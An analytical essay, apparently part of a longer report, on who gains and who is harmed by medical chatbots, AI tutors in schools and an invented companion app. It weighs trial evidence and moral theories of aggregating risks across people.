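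A medical chatbot might help and harm the same person, whereas the invented companion app benefits adults and harms minors. For example, a woman might use the chatbot to avoid an unnecessary appointment in March, then wait too long to seek care for an asthma attack after using it again in June. Who ends up worse off depends heavily on whether such cases are typical.

Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot five medical questions a year, and one answer in 1,000 wrongly delays care. If the errors are spread at random, about 5,000 people a year suffer a delay, and over 20 years nearly one user in ten suffers at least one. Suppose instead that half of the errors fall on the 100,000 people who are worst at describing symptoms. The number of errors is the same, but over 20 years 39% of that group would suffer at least one delay, compared with 5% of everyone else.

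The evidence so far suggests that harm depends on both the complaint and the person. The largest differences in the ChatGPT Health results are between complaints, with error rates ranging from 0% for strokes to 88% for asthma attacks. Anybody can have a stroke, but someone with asthma will have more asthma attacks, so a chatbot that handles asthma badly harms a particular group even if it treats men and women, and rich and poor, alike. People who write poorly, speak a minority dialect or own no measuring devices would also be at a disadvantage whatever their complaint, though the size of that disadvantage is unknown.

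There is little research on what people do after using a chatbot. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026) reviews studies of self-diagnosis and finds that they mostly measured what people intended to do. Lawsuits over dangerous advice, like those over teenagers' deaths, can't show how common such harm is.

To find out who gains and who is harmed, researchers would need records that follow the same people through many questions. For each question, the records should show whether it was about the user or a child, what the chatbot advised, what the user did next, and what a clinician diagnosed in the following weeks. They should also show the user's language and whether the user could have seen a doctor instead. AI companies have the conversations and health services have the diagnoses, so someone would have to link the two with patients'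 consent.

Researchers could then count how often the same person suffers more than one harmful delay. In the invented example, about 10 people in a million would have two or more in a year if the errors were random, and about 28 if half of the errors fell on the people who describe their symptoms worst. Only a service with millions of users could detect that difference within a year. To find out whether users were better off than they would be without the chatbot, researchers would need a randomised release, like the one OpenAI could use for a new model. They would count late arrivals at hospital with conditions such as ketoacidosis, separately for people with and without a doctor.

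## Who gains and who is harmed by AI tutors and chatbots in schoolwork

Claims about AI in education often fail to distinguish between two kinds of product that pupils can use for homework. Developers design tutoring tools to teach, so a good one holds back the answer, asks what the pupil has tried and offers a hint. They build general assistants such as ChatGPT mainly for adults who want something done, and these usually give the answer straight away.

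An accountant who uses a chatbot to draft a routine letter gets the letter and saves half an hour. A pupil who uses it to solve ten equations also saves half an hour, but she misses the practice, which was the only reason to solve them. If a company counted the time saved as a benefit for both of them, it would be counting the pupil's loss as a gain.

### The Turkish experiment

The clearest evidence of this harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The researchers tested two chatbots on nearly a thousand pupils in about 50 classes at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops.

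Only the practice differed between classes. Some pupils had just their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chatbot, similar to ChatGPT and running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes had a guarded tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes. In the table, each chatbot's score is the average score of pupils without a chatbot, out of 100, plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

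| | Notes and textbook only | Plain chatbot | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48%, but pupils who used it scored 17% lower on the exam than pupils who had only a textbook. They didn't feel they had learned any less than others. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives results by group. In practice, pupils with below-median grades gained about 18 points, against 10 for those above the median, so the gap between strong and weak pupils narrowed. The researchers found no clear sign that it had narrowed on the exam. If the chatbot's maker had seen only the practice scores, it could truthfully have announced both higher marks and a smaller gap.

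Practice scores were misleading for the guarded tutor too, since it more than doubled them without improving exam results. Its users also wrongly believed they had done better on the exam. An auditor should therefore ask for scores on a test that pupils take without the product, and treat homework marks and satisfaction as weak evidence of learning.

Pupils' most common message to the plain chatbot was some form of "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent that message, GPT-4 answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered pupils' practice marks but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions, which suggests that pupils copied the answers without following the working. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which should raise practice scores further but is no reason to expect pupils who copy to learn more.

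The exam loss was about 0.2 standard deviations. The exam closely matched the practice and came straight after it, so we can't tell how long the loss lasted. The pupils were fairly privileged. For 77% of them, both parents had a college degree, and 62% had private tutors. The paper has no separate results by sex or family income.

### Older students with ordinary chatbots

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from ALEKS, a maths practice platform, and concludes that generative AI has reduced the time students spend on maths problems and the knowledge they build. Four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The researchers analysed existing records and did not run an experiment, so something other than AI may explain part of the decline. But the records show students' ordinary use of the platform, which a classroom experiment misses.

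An ordinary chatbot can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, then took a test without it. Students who had access to AI scored higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among those who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them. The researchers assigned access at random, but students chose how to use it, so differences between the students may explain part of this difference in lasting gains.

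*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and technology subjects, in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. Stronger students may be more likely to use AI well. In a trial with 318 university students, *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), those with more prior knowledge or from higher-ranked universities used AI more actively and critically and tended to gain more from it.

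### Tools that schools use to teach

Trials of tutoring tools are more encouraging, though the gains vary a lot. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that suggests replies to a human tutor during online maths lessons. The tutor can edit or ignore the suggestions, and pupils don't interact with the AI. The researchers randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors, who taught 1,013 pupils aged roughly 8 to 12 in the southern United States. The pupils qualified for tutoring because they were below grade level, and 67% were economically disadvantaged.

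Pupils passed the test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time when their tutor had the tool, compared with 62% when the tutor didn't. The gain was largest among pupils with lower-rated tutors, whose pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. Wang and colleagues found no significant gain on the year-end maths test, but the trial lasted only two months and most pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool, so a gain would have been hard to detect. Their main analysis splits the results by type of tutor, not by the pupil's sex, income or earlier scores.

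*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in Nigeria that used a general AI assistant as an English tutor. Pupils aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City used Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, in after-school lessons. They worked in pairs for up to twelve 90-minute sessions, with a teacher in the room, and started from prompts that told the chatbot to teach. After six weeks, pupils who had won a place by lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who had not. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their school's own exam, which covered the whole year.

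Pupils with higher earlier marks and pupils from better-off families gained more, although pupils across the whole range gained something. The researchers suggest that many of the poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before. Girls seemed to gain much more than boys, but the researchers warn that a girls-only school with weak earlier results may explain the difference. Leaving out one large school cuts the average effect on the full test, which included digital skills and knowledge of AI, from 0.31 to 0.16.

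Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a similar gain from Sierra Leone. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. Half of the classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's chatbot Gemini, in two of their four weekly lessons, and their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and scored the tests.

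The longest trial, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), found much smaller gains. It followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils in remedial maths used Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what other research suggests for Khan Academy without AI. The median pupil messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and just 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

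*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that British secondary pupils with an AI tutor did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone. Human tutors checked each message the AI drafted, and the researchers measured only short-term results. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* sets out a larger trial with 1,200 pupils that lasts a full term and ends with an independent standardised test.

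Adults who choose to study also learn well from AI. In *StudentBench* (2026), people preparing for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school, gained as much from AI tutors as from human ones. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains among university students. We can't assume that either result holds for schoolchildren, many of whom would rather not be studying.

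### Strong pupils and weak pupils

Many people fear that AI will help strong pupils and harm weak ones. So far, the trials support only part of that fear.

| Trial | Average effect, in standard deviations unless stated | Difference by earlier attainment |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain chatbot | −0.2 on an immediate exam | None clear |
| Turkey, guarded tutor | About zero | None clear |
| Southern United States, Tutor CoPilot | +4 points in lesson pass rate | Not compared, as all pupils were below grade level |
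| Nigeria, Copilot with teachers | +0.24 in English | Stronger pupils gained more |
| Sierra Leone, Gemini with teachers | +0.26 in maths | Stronger pupils gained more |
| Tennessee, Khanmigo | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | None clear |

Trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone found that the gap between strong and weak pupils widened, but none of the trials covered here found that strong pupils gained while weak ones lost. In Turkey, pupils with below-median grades lost about 4 points on the exam after using the plain chatbot, and those above the median lost about 7, though the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups of pupils, but their results rule out only large ones.

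The results from Sierra Leone come closest to the feared pattern. Each extra standard deviation of starting skill was associated with a further gain of 0.195. If that linear trend held for the weakest pupils, those more than about 1.3 standard deviations below average, or roughly one in eleven, would have done worse with Gemini than without it. This is only a projection, and a trend fitted to all the pupils is a poor guide to the few at the bottom. Google and Fab AI could check it by publishing the estimated effect for the weakest tenth, with its confidence interval.

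A weak pupil who gains less than a strong one isn't in the harmed group, but she may still lose out if schools or employers choose people by rank.

### The pupils these trials missed

De Simone and colleagues chose Nigerian schools with computer labs, and the trial in Sierra Leone supplied tablets or computers. Neither trial can show what happens to pupils in a school without devices when nearby schools get an AI tutor. The Nigerian pupils were also volunteers, and only 52% of those invited signed up.

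Many of these volunteers did not sit the final test (36% of those offered the tutor and 50% of the comparison group). The researchers allowed for this difference by trimming the highest or lowest scorers, and the effect stayed positive. This supports a positive average effect for pupils who would have taken the test whether or not they were offered the tutor, but the effect on those who left is unknown. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) has the same weakness. It reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations for British teenagers who revised science with an AI tutor called Medly, but 31% of the 929 pupils never took the final test, with more missing from the comparison group.

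Other pupils stay in the data but hardly use the tool. Oreopoulos and Low describe the "5 percent problem", in which the best results for learning software come from a small minority who choose to use it a lot. A company that publishes results only for regular users leaves out most pupils. The fair measure is the average for every pupil offered the tool, which the trials in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Tennessee all report.

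Evidence is thinnest for children under 13. Google and Fab AI restricted their trial to pupils aged 13 or over and left out some classes with many younger children. The younger pupils in the Tutor CoPilot trial never spoke to the AI. Some of the Tennessee pupils were 11 or 12, but they rarely used the chatbot, so they will have learned little from it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) covers two trials of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. Nearly half of the children left to work alone never used the platform, and the rest averaged 2 to 5 minutes a week.

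*An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes a study in which primary pupils got better at maths word problems with a specially built chatbot. It cautions that this is a single study and that young children may be especially bad at judging what a chatbot tells them. There seems to be no trial of how general assistants affect ten-year-olds' learning, although a ten-year-old with a phone can easily use these assistants.

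### Two reviews of the evidence

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, spent a year on a "premortem" of AI in education. *A new direction for students in an AI world* (January 2026) concludes that the risks to children currently overshadow the benefits. Brookings worries most that pupils who hand their thinking over to AI will not learn to think for themselves. Rebecca Winthrop, one of the report's authors, was talking about AI that "tells them what the answer is", according to Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026). Her warning fits the plain chatbot in Turkey much better than a tool that gives hints.

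A claim that risks outweigh benefits needs the same checks as a company's claim of net benefit. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, praises the report's breadth but objects that it does not systematically weigh the evidence. A reader can take the report's list of risks seriously without accepting its conclusion that they outweigh the benefits.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes a narrower claim in its *Digital Education Outlook* (2026), that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use, but that otherwise pupils who hand tasks over to it perform better without really learning more. Most of the trials fit this claim, but there are exceptions in both directions. Contractor and Reyes found lasting gains among undergraduates who used an ordinary chatbot as a tutor, with no teacher directing them. In Turkey, the guarded tutor had teachers'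 solutions and careful instructions, yet its users did no better on the exam than pupils with a textbook.

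## Deciding whether gains to some can justify harm to others

Two regulators with the same complete figures on a product could still disagree about whether to allow it if they weigh risks against benefits differently. *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (Hansson, 2004) distinguishes two ways of doing so. In collectivist risk-weighing, the standard in risk analysis, an option is acceptable if the total benefits to everyone exceed the total risks. In individualist risk-weighing, it is acceptable only if each exposed person's own benefit outweighs their own risk. Ethics committees use this stricter standard for clinical trials.

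The hypothetical companion app passes the collectivist test because its 900,000 adult users gain 90,000 wellbeing-years in total, while its 100,000 minors lose 10,000. It fails the individualist test because each minor runs a 5% risk of losing 2 points of life satisfaction for a year and gains nothing in return. An individualist would approve the app for adults and refuse it for minors.

Hansson suggests that the two practices grew out of custom and social relations, without much explicit argument for either. A company that adds up gains and harms because its industry has always done so therefore still needs to justify it. A companion chatbot could fall under either practice, since it is a consumer product that some people use as a kind of therapy.

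### The case for adding everything up

Utilitarians favour the sum because it counts everyone's wellbeing equally. If a regulator bans the invented app to protect 5,000 minors, 900,000 adults are worse off than they would be with it. *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory* (Erman and Möller, 2018) reports that defenders of cost–benefit analysis also argue that a society with limited resources has no other reasonable way to decide about risks.

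The economist John Harsanyi offered a deeper argument. He imagined people choosing the rules of a society when they know what share of the population will be in each position but not which position they will have. Harsanyi thought they would choose the rules with the highest expected wellbeing. Someone who knew only that she would be one of the app's million users would have a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 0.5% chance of losing 2. Her expected gain is 0.08 points, so she would allow the app.

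The political philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, but in his version people know nothing about their chances. He concluded that they would choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk. People who reasoned that way would refuse the app, because its worst position is being a harmed minor. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so applying his rule to one app is a stretch.

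His other objection, that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons (*A Theory of Justice*, 1971), is easier to apply. Someone may sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist for years of comfort, because the same person experiences both. In the invented app, some people gain and others lose, and nobody experiences the total of +80,000. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, makes the same objection to cost–benefit analysis and adds that physical harm deserves special priority because it impairs people's basic ability to act.

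In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson gives an example in which minimizing expected deaths seems unfair. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair and infringe his rights. But refusing means about nine more deaths on average, and the neighbours are separate persons too, so respect for the separateness of persons doesn't settle the matter by itself.

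The Kaldor–Hicks test doesn't justify harm to the losers either, since it requires only that the winners could compensate them, not that they do. Its best defence is that governments make thousands of decisions, so people who lose from one will gain from others, and nearly everyone comes out ahead. That works only if the losses fall on different people each time. A teenager who is prone to compulsive use may be harmed by a companion app, a social network and a video game in turn. An auditor who encounters this defence should ask who lost from earlier decisions about similar products.

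### Priority to the worse off

Another response is to keep adding up gains and losses, but to give more weight to those that fall on people who are badly off. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended the underlying idea with two cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism. Suppose Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face 10 days each. We can spare Blue all her pain or spare all the others theirs. Most people would help Blue. Now suppose everyone faces 100 days, and we can spare Blue all 100 or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days each. Here it seems better to help everyone.

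The possible benefits to Blue and to each other person are almost the same in the two cases. The main difference is that Blue is far worse off than everybody else in one of them. Parfit concluded that people have stronger claims the worse off they are.

Giving priority to the worse off doesn't automatically favour the minors. A cheerful 15-year-old whose life satisfaction falls from 8 to 6 is still doing better than an isolated widower who rises from 3 to 3.1. A regulator who applies this principle therefore needs to know how well off people are as well as how much they change, and the invented figures cover only the changes.

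Critics object that giving priority to the worse off still involves adding up gains and losses, so enough small gains can outweigh any loss. Even if each harmed minor's loss counted five times over, the invented app's gains would exceed its losses by 40,000 wellbeing-years. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2018), in a paper summarised on PhilArchive, argue that egalitarian views, which consider how people fare relative to one another, respect the separateness of persons more fully than views that give priority to the worse off.

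### Comparing complaints one by one

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism judges actions without adding up gains and losses across people. On his view, an action is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, describes two limits on reasonable rejection. A person may object to a principle only because of what it means for single individuals, so people can't combine their complaints. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle for burdening you when every alternative would burden somebody else much more. The complaints that count are those that people in a given position normally have reason to make, so an eccentric taste carries little weight.

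A contractualist therefore looks for the strongest single complaint against each option. If the regulator allows the invented app, a harmed minor can complain of losing 2 points. If the regulator forbids it, an adult can complain of missing out on a gain of 0.1 points. The minor's complaint is 20 times as strong, so the contractualist rejects the app, however many adults would gain from it.

This view is attractive because a regulator could defend the decision to each person individually. She could tell any adult that he gave up a small pleasure to spare someone a serious harm. If she allowed the app, she would have to tell the harmed minor that many people had each gained a little, which gives the minor no reason of her own to accept the harm.

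But ignoring numbers altogether can produce strange results. Suppose five swimmers are trapped on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before they drown. Each swimmer has the same complaint against being left, so a strict contractualist might toss a coin. Scanlon replies that the one swimmer balances one of the five, and that tossing a coin would treat the other four as if they weren't there. Numbers can therefore break a tie, but only when the complaints on both sides are about equally strong, and not all contractualists accept this argument.

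Parfit gives a harder case, in which the competing complaints are unequal and so there is no tie to break. Blue and a million other people will die at 30 unless we act. We can let Blue live to 70, or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years under the second option, while each of the others would lose only 5 under the first. If we compare complaints one by one, we must let Blue live to 70, and the others together lose five million years of life. Parfit thought this clearly wrong, and it is hard to disagree.

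In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) writes that his two particular contributions to the idea that our actions should be justifiable to others "may well have been mistakes". One of them was to build a specific moral theory on that idea. A regulator can still use his method to find the person with the strongest objection to a product, but shouldn't treat the result as settled moral theory.

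### Whether small claims add up

In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. Most people think the station should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. Someone who simply adds up wellbeing must accept that the irritation of enough viewers would outweigh his pain. Some utilitarians avoid this conclusion by judging general rules instead of single actions, since a rule of rescuing people in Jones's position may do the most good overall.

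Norcross (1997), in *Comparing harms*, discusses an even starker case, in which killing one innocent person would end a vast number of minor headaches. Adding up the small benefits is supposed to look absurd here. But Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most of us already accept such trades, because we accept that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and better for them to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day. If both claims are true, and if "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, it is better for one person to die than for five million to have headaches.

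People seem to accept tiny risks to avoid headaches, for example when they drive to a shop for painkillers. But the two comparisons are persuasive for different reasons. One death seems better than five million risks because about five of the five million people would die, and the chance that nobody would is under 1%. Accepting the risks to prevent headaches seems reasonable because each person's own risk is so small. Someone who always counted the expected deaths would refuse to let five people die to prevent headaches. If they always considered each person's own risk instead, they would rather spread a tiny risk among five million people than let one person certainly die. Either approach avoids Norcross's conclusion, but only by giving up something that most people believe.

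Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends adding up only relevant claims, meaning those that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Voorhoeve uses this view to explain why many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, suggests that a claim is relevant if we could sympathise with a person who put it ahead of the strongest competing claim.

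Few of us would sympathise with an adult who insisted on gaining 0.1 points if it meant a teenager lost 2. On this view, the adults' claims therefore don't count, and the invented app fails. But suppose the average gain of 0.1 came from 90,000 very lonely adults who gained one point each, while the other 810,000 gained nothing. We might well sympathise with one of those lonely adults. If so, the group's 90,000 wellbeing-years would count in full against the minors' 10,000, and the app would pass.

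Adding up the gains and losses gives the same total for both versions of the app. An auditor who finds Voorhoeve's view convincing also needs to know how many adults gain a lot, and a trial that reports only the average gain doesn't show this.

On the middle view, if one minor died because of the app, all 90,000 lonely adults' claims to a one-point benefit would become irrelevant. Some people will think this is right, but it is awkward that a regulator's whole decision could depend on one death when it is often unclear whether a chatbot caused it.

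### Judging a risk before or after anyone is hurt

So far, we have counted the harmed minor's complaint as a full 2-point loss. But on the day the invented app launches, nobody knows which 5,000 minors it will harm, and each of the 100,000 has a 5% chance of being one of them. Contractualists disagree about whether this uncertainty should weaken a minor's complaint. On the ex ante view, we judge a risk before the event and discount each person's complaint by how unlikely that person is to be harmed. On the ex post view, we count the complaint of whoever will end up harmed at full strength, even if we can't yet name that person.

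The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a vaccine example, which Rüger (2018) sets out and criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. A riskier vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. For any one child, the safe vaccine has an expected value of 8 and the risky one 9.99, so somebody who cared only about that child would choose the risky one.

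The same is true of every child, so Frick would give all of them the risky vaccine, although about 1,000 would die. He could tell each family that he had done what was best for their child on the evidence available. He would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names he knew, because he couldn't say the same to their families.

The table applies both views to the invented app for different numbers of harmed minors. Each adult still gains 0.1 points, and nobody receives compensation.

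| Minors who lose 2 points | Total, in wellbeing-years | Each minor's expected loss | Judged before the event | Judged after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +70,000 | 0.2 | Fails | Fails |
| 5,000 | +80,000 | 0.1 | Tie | Fails |
| 1,000 | +88,000 | 0.02 | Passes | Fails |

With 5,000 harmed minors, each minor's expected loss equals each adult's expected gain. If the number of people on each side can break a tie, the 900,000 adults' gains take priority. A slightly higher estimate of the harm would reverse that result, so an auditor who judges the app before the harm occurs needs a precise estimate of the risk to minors. The existing evidence on companions can't provide one.

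The choice between the two views matters most when each person's risk is tiny but the number of people is huge. Suppose a companion app has 10 million teenage users and each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying because of it. A modest benefit to each teenager could justify such a small risk in advance. Yet we should expect about ten deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is less than 1 in 20,000. If we judge the app after the event, about ten teenagers have died because of it, and no modest benefit to anyone else is comparable to a death.

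Even contractualists who judge risks after the event ignore some of them. Endörfer counts only foreseeable harms, meaning those that each of n people has roughly a 1/n chance of suffering, or that are close to 100% likely to befall at least one of them. These thresholds differ, because if each person's risk is 1/n, the chance of at least one victim is only about 63%. It reaches 95% when each person's risk is about 3/n. A regulator who adopted this approach would have to choose a threshold.

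### Objections to both moments

Rüger argues against the ex ante view with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. One box is ordinary glass, and a shot at it would kill the person inside. The other 25 are heavy glass, and shots at them would disfigure the hostages, leaving each with a wellbeing of 9.5 out of 10. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the one box or the other 25. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary glass box, a contractualist on either view would protect her.

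If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected wellbeing is 9.6 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.5 if he shoots at the others. A contractualist who judges before the event would then let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why it should matter morally that the boxes are opaque.

Companies face a version of this problem. If the maker of a companion app doesn't know which teenagers are vulnerable, each teenager's complaint is weak, but once it finds out, the vulnerable ones have a very strong complaint. The company therefore seems better off not finding out. Frick's partial answer is that ignorance excuses us only when finding out would cost more than we could reasonably be expected to spend. A company that stores every conversation could probably identify some vulnerable users cheaply, so ignorance gives it only a limited excuse.

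*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* goes further and proposes discounting a complaint only for objective risk, meaning real chance in the world, and not for our ignorance. If the 5,000 minors were already certain to be harmed when they signed up, because of something about them that nobody had noticed, their complaints would keep their full strength.

Judging complaints by each person's risk before the event (the ex ante view) can also direct protection to the wrong people. Suppose a company can protect either 1,000 teenagers who each have a 10% risk of serious harm or a million who each have a 0.1% risk. Protecting the million would prevent about 1,000 cases instead of 100, but the ex ante view gives priority to the high-risk teenagers because each has a complaint 100 times as strong. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that this view matches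 our intuitions in many such cases, but that it may be impossible to make it match all of them.

Judging after the event faces equally serious objections. Debris from planes will occasionally hit somebody, and that person's injury is worse than any passenger's loss from not flying. A contractualist who counted the injury in full would seem to have to ban air travel. Endörfer replies that if the victim receives enough compensation to make up for the injury, the passengers who would lose their flights have the strongest remaining complaint, so flying is permissible.

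Endörfer also uses a compensation case to argue against the ex ante view. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million risk of an injury that $500,000 would fully compensate for. An airline could pay $500,000 to each injured person, or instead pay everyone 50 cents in advance. The two policies are worth the same to each person beforehand, so a contractualist who judges before the event can't object to the 50 cents. But it would be callous to tell somebody who had lost an arm that 50 cents was all he was due.

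For the invented app, £130 million would cover either £26,000 for each harmed minor or £1,300 for every minor. Only the £26,000 payment would come close to making up for a loss of 2 points.

Money can't make up for a death, so Endörfer would allow an activity that risks killing people only if it prevents a greater number of comparable harms, as speeding ambulances do when they save more people than they kill. A company whose companion app will foreseeably lead to some deaths would have to show that the app prevents more. The app might do so by keeping enough lonely people from suicide, but the company would need evidence about deaths, not figures on comfort or engagement.

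Ambulances also show why some philosophers want to judge a risk both before and after we know who is in danger. Many people would let a city's ambulances speed if that saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. Far fewer would forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian she can see, even if the delay would kill the five patients on board. Similarly, a regulator might accept the small risk of releasing a chatbot, but reject a design that avoids annoying other users with interruptions by carrying on as normal even after a particular teenager has described a plan to kill himself.

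The philosopher Suikkanen combines the two views by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. Scanlon judged risks after the event in his 1998 book but has since moved towards judging them in advance. Horton (2017, summarised on PhilArchive) argues that a rule of minimising the strongest complaint gives implausible results in some cases, whether we judge risks before or after the event. Because philosophers disagree, an auditor should report both the risk to each exposed person and the number of people the product will probably harm. A company that publishes only the individual risk favours, perhaps unintentionally, the view that risks should be judged in advance.

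### Why a ban on all risk would forbid driving

The simplest way to protect minorities would be to forbid exposing people to risks that don't benefit them. Hansson shows that this would stop all car traffic, because a stranger's drive across Stockholm slightly raises your chance of dying in an accident and does nothing for you. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, extends the objection to contractualism in general, arguing that its principles either add up gains and losses across people under another name or would rule out almost everything people do. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, accepts that an unlimited right against risk is untenable, and defends a right not to be exposed to risk without sufficient reason.

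Hansson reaches an answer by loosening the strict rule step by step. You may expose me to the risk of your driving if I may expose you to the risk of mine, since we both benefit. People can also exchange different risks, as when you live near a factory whose products only I use and I live near one whose products only you use.

That suggests a rule allowing any risk that is part of a social system that, on balance, benefits the person exposed. But this rule would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be on its own. Hansson therefore adds that the system must be equitable, so that everyone at risk gets a fair share of its advantages.

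The maker of the invented app could argue that it meets this condition, because minors grow up. A girl who uses the app for three years before she turns 18 has an expected loss of 0.3 points, and three years of adult use would make up for it. Even a minor who loses 2 points would recover them after 20 years as an adult user. But these users would get the same gains in adulthood if the company had kept minors out. Endörfer cites the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's argument that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. If an adults-only version is feasible, a system could benefit these users without exposing them as minors.

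Every view, including simply adding up gains and harms, favours the adults-only version if the age check is perfect and burdens no one. The views diverge when separating the groups is burdensome or unreliable. Suppose every adult faced a small, certain nuisance to prove their age, and each minor had a very small chance of serious harm. If we compare individual complaints before anyone is harmed, each adult's may be stronger than each minor's, even though some minor is sure to be hurt.

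The argument from mutual advantage is weakest for people who take no part in the exchange. One of the contractualists' standard examples is Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and is killed by debris from a passing plane. Contractualists can reply that Jeb benefits from a society in which people are free to live as they choose, because that freedom also protects his way of life. The reply is reasonable for air travel, but when stated this generally, it could excuse almost any risk.

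It would not excuse the use of Grok to undress women in photographs. The women got nothing in return and had no reason to want strangers to have that freedom. Endörfer notes that people can also reject a practice because it is stigmatising, discriminatory or a threat to their autonomy, however small the risk and whatever compensation they get.

### What changes when the harmed are children

Adults can accept risks for themselves, within limits that Scanlon's account of responsibility explains. Suppose city officials have to move hazardous waste and warn everyone to stay indoors. A man who climbs over the barriers to have a look and damages his lungs has no complaint against them, because they gave him a good opportunity to avoid the harm. An adult who keeps using a companion app after a clear warning is in a similar position, if he could stop without much difficulty.

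A child's opportunity to avoid harm does less than an adult's to justify the risk. A 14-year-old is less able to judge a warning, and may be using the app because she is already unhappy, so her tap on "accept" justifies little. Her wishes still matter, and a 17-year-old's choice deserves more weight. Parents can give permission, but they don't bear the risk themselves, and many never get the chance to decide because their children keep conversations with the app private.

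People who deal with children also have a stronger duty of care. Drivers are supposed to slow down near a school because children may run into the road, and the fact that an adult would have looked first is no excuse. In negligence law, the Hand formula compares the total cost of avoiding a risk with the total expected loss. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* points out that lawyers rarely explain why these totals are the right things to compare when different people bear the costs and the losses. If a company owes a duty of care to each child who uses its product, it can't meet that duty by pointing to benefits for adults.

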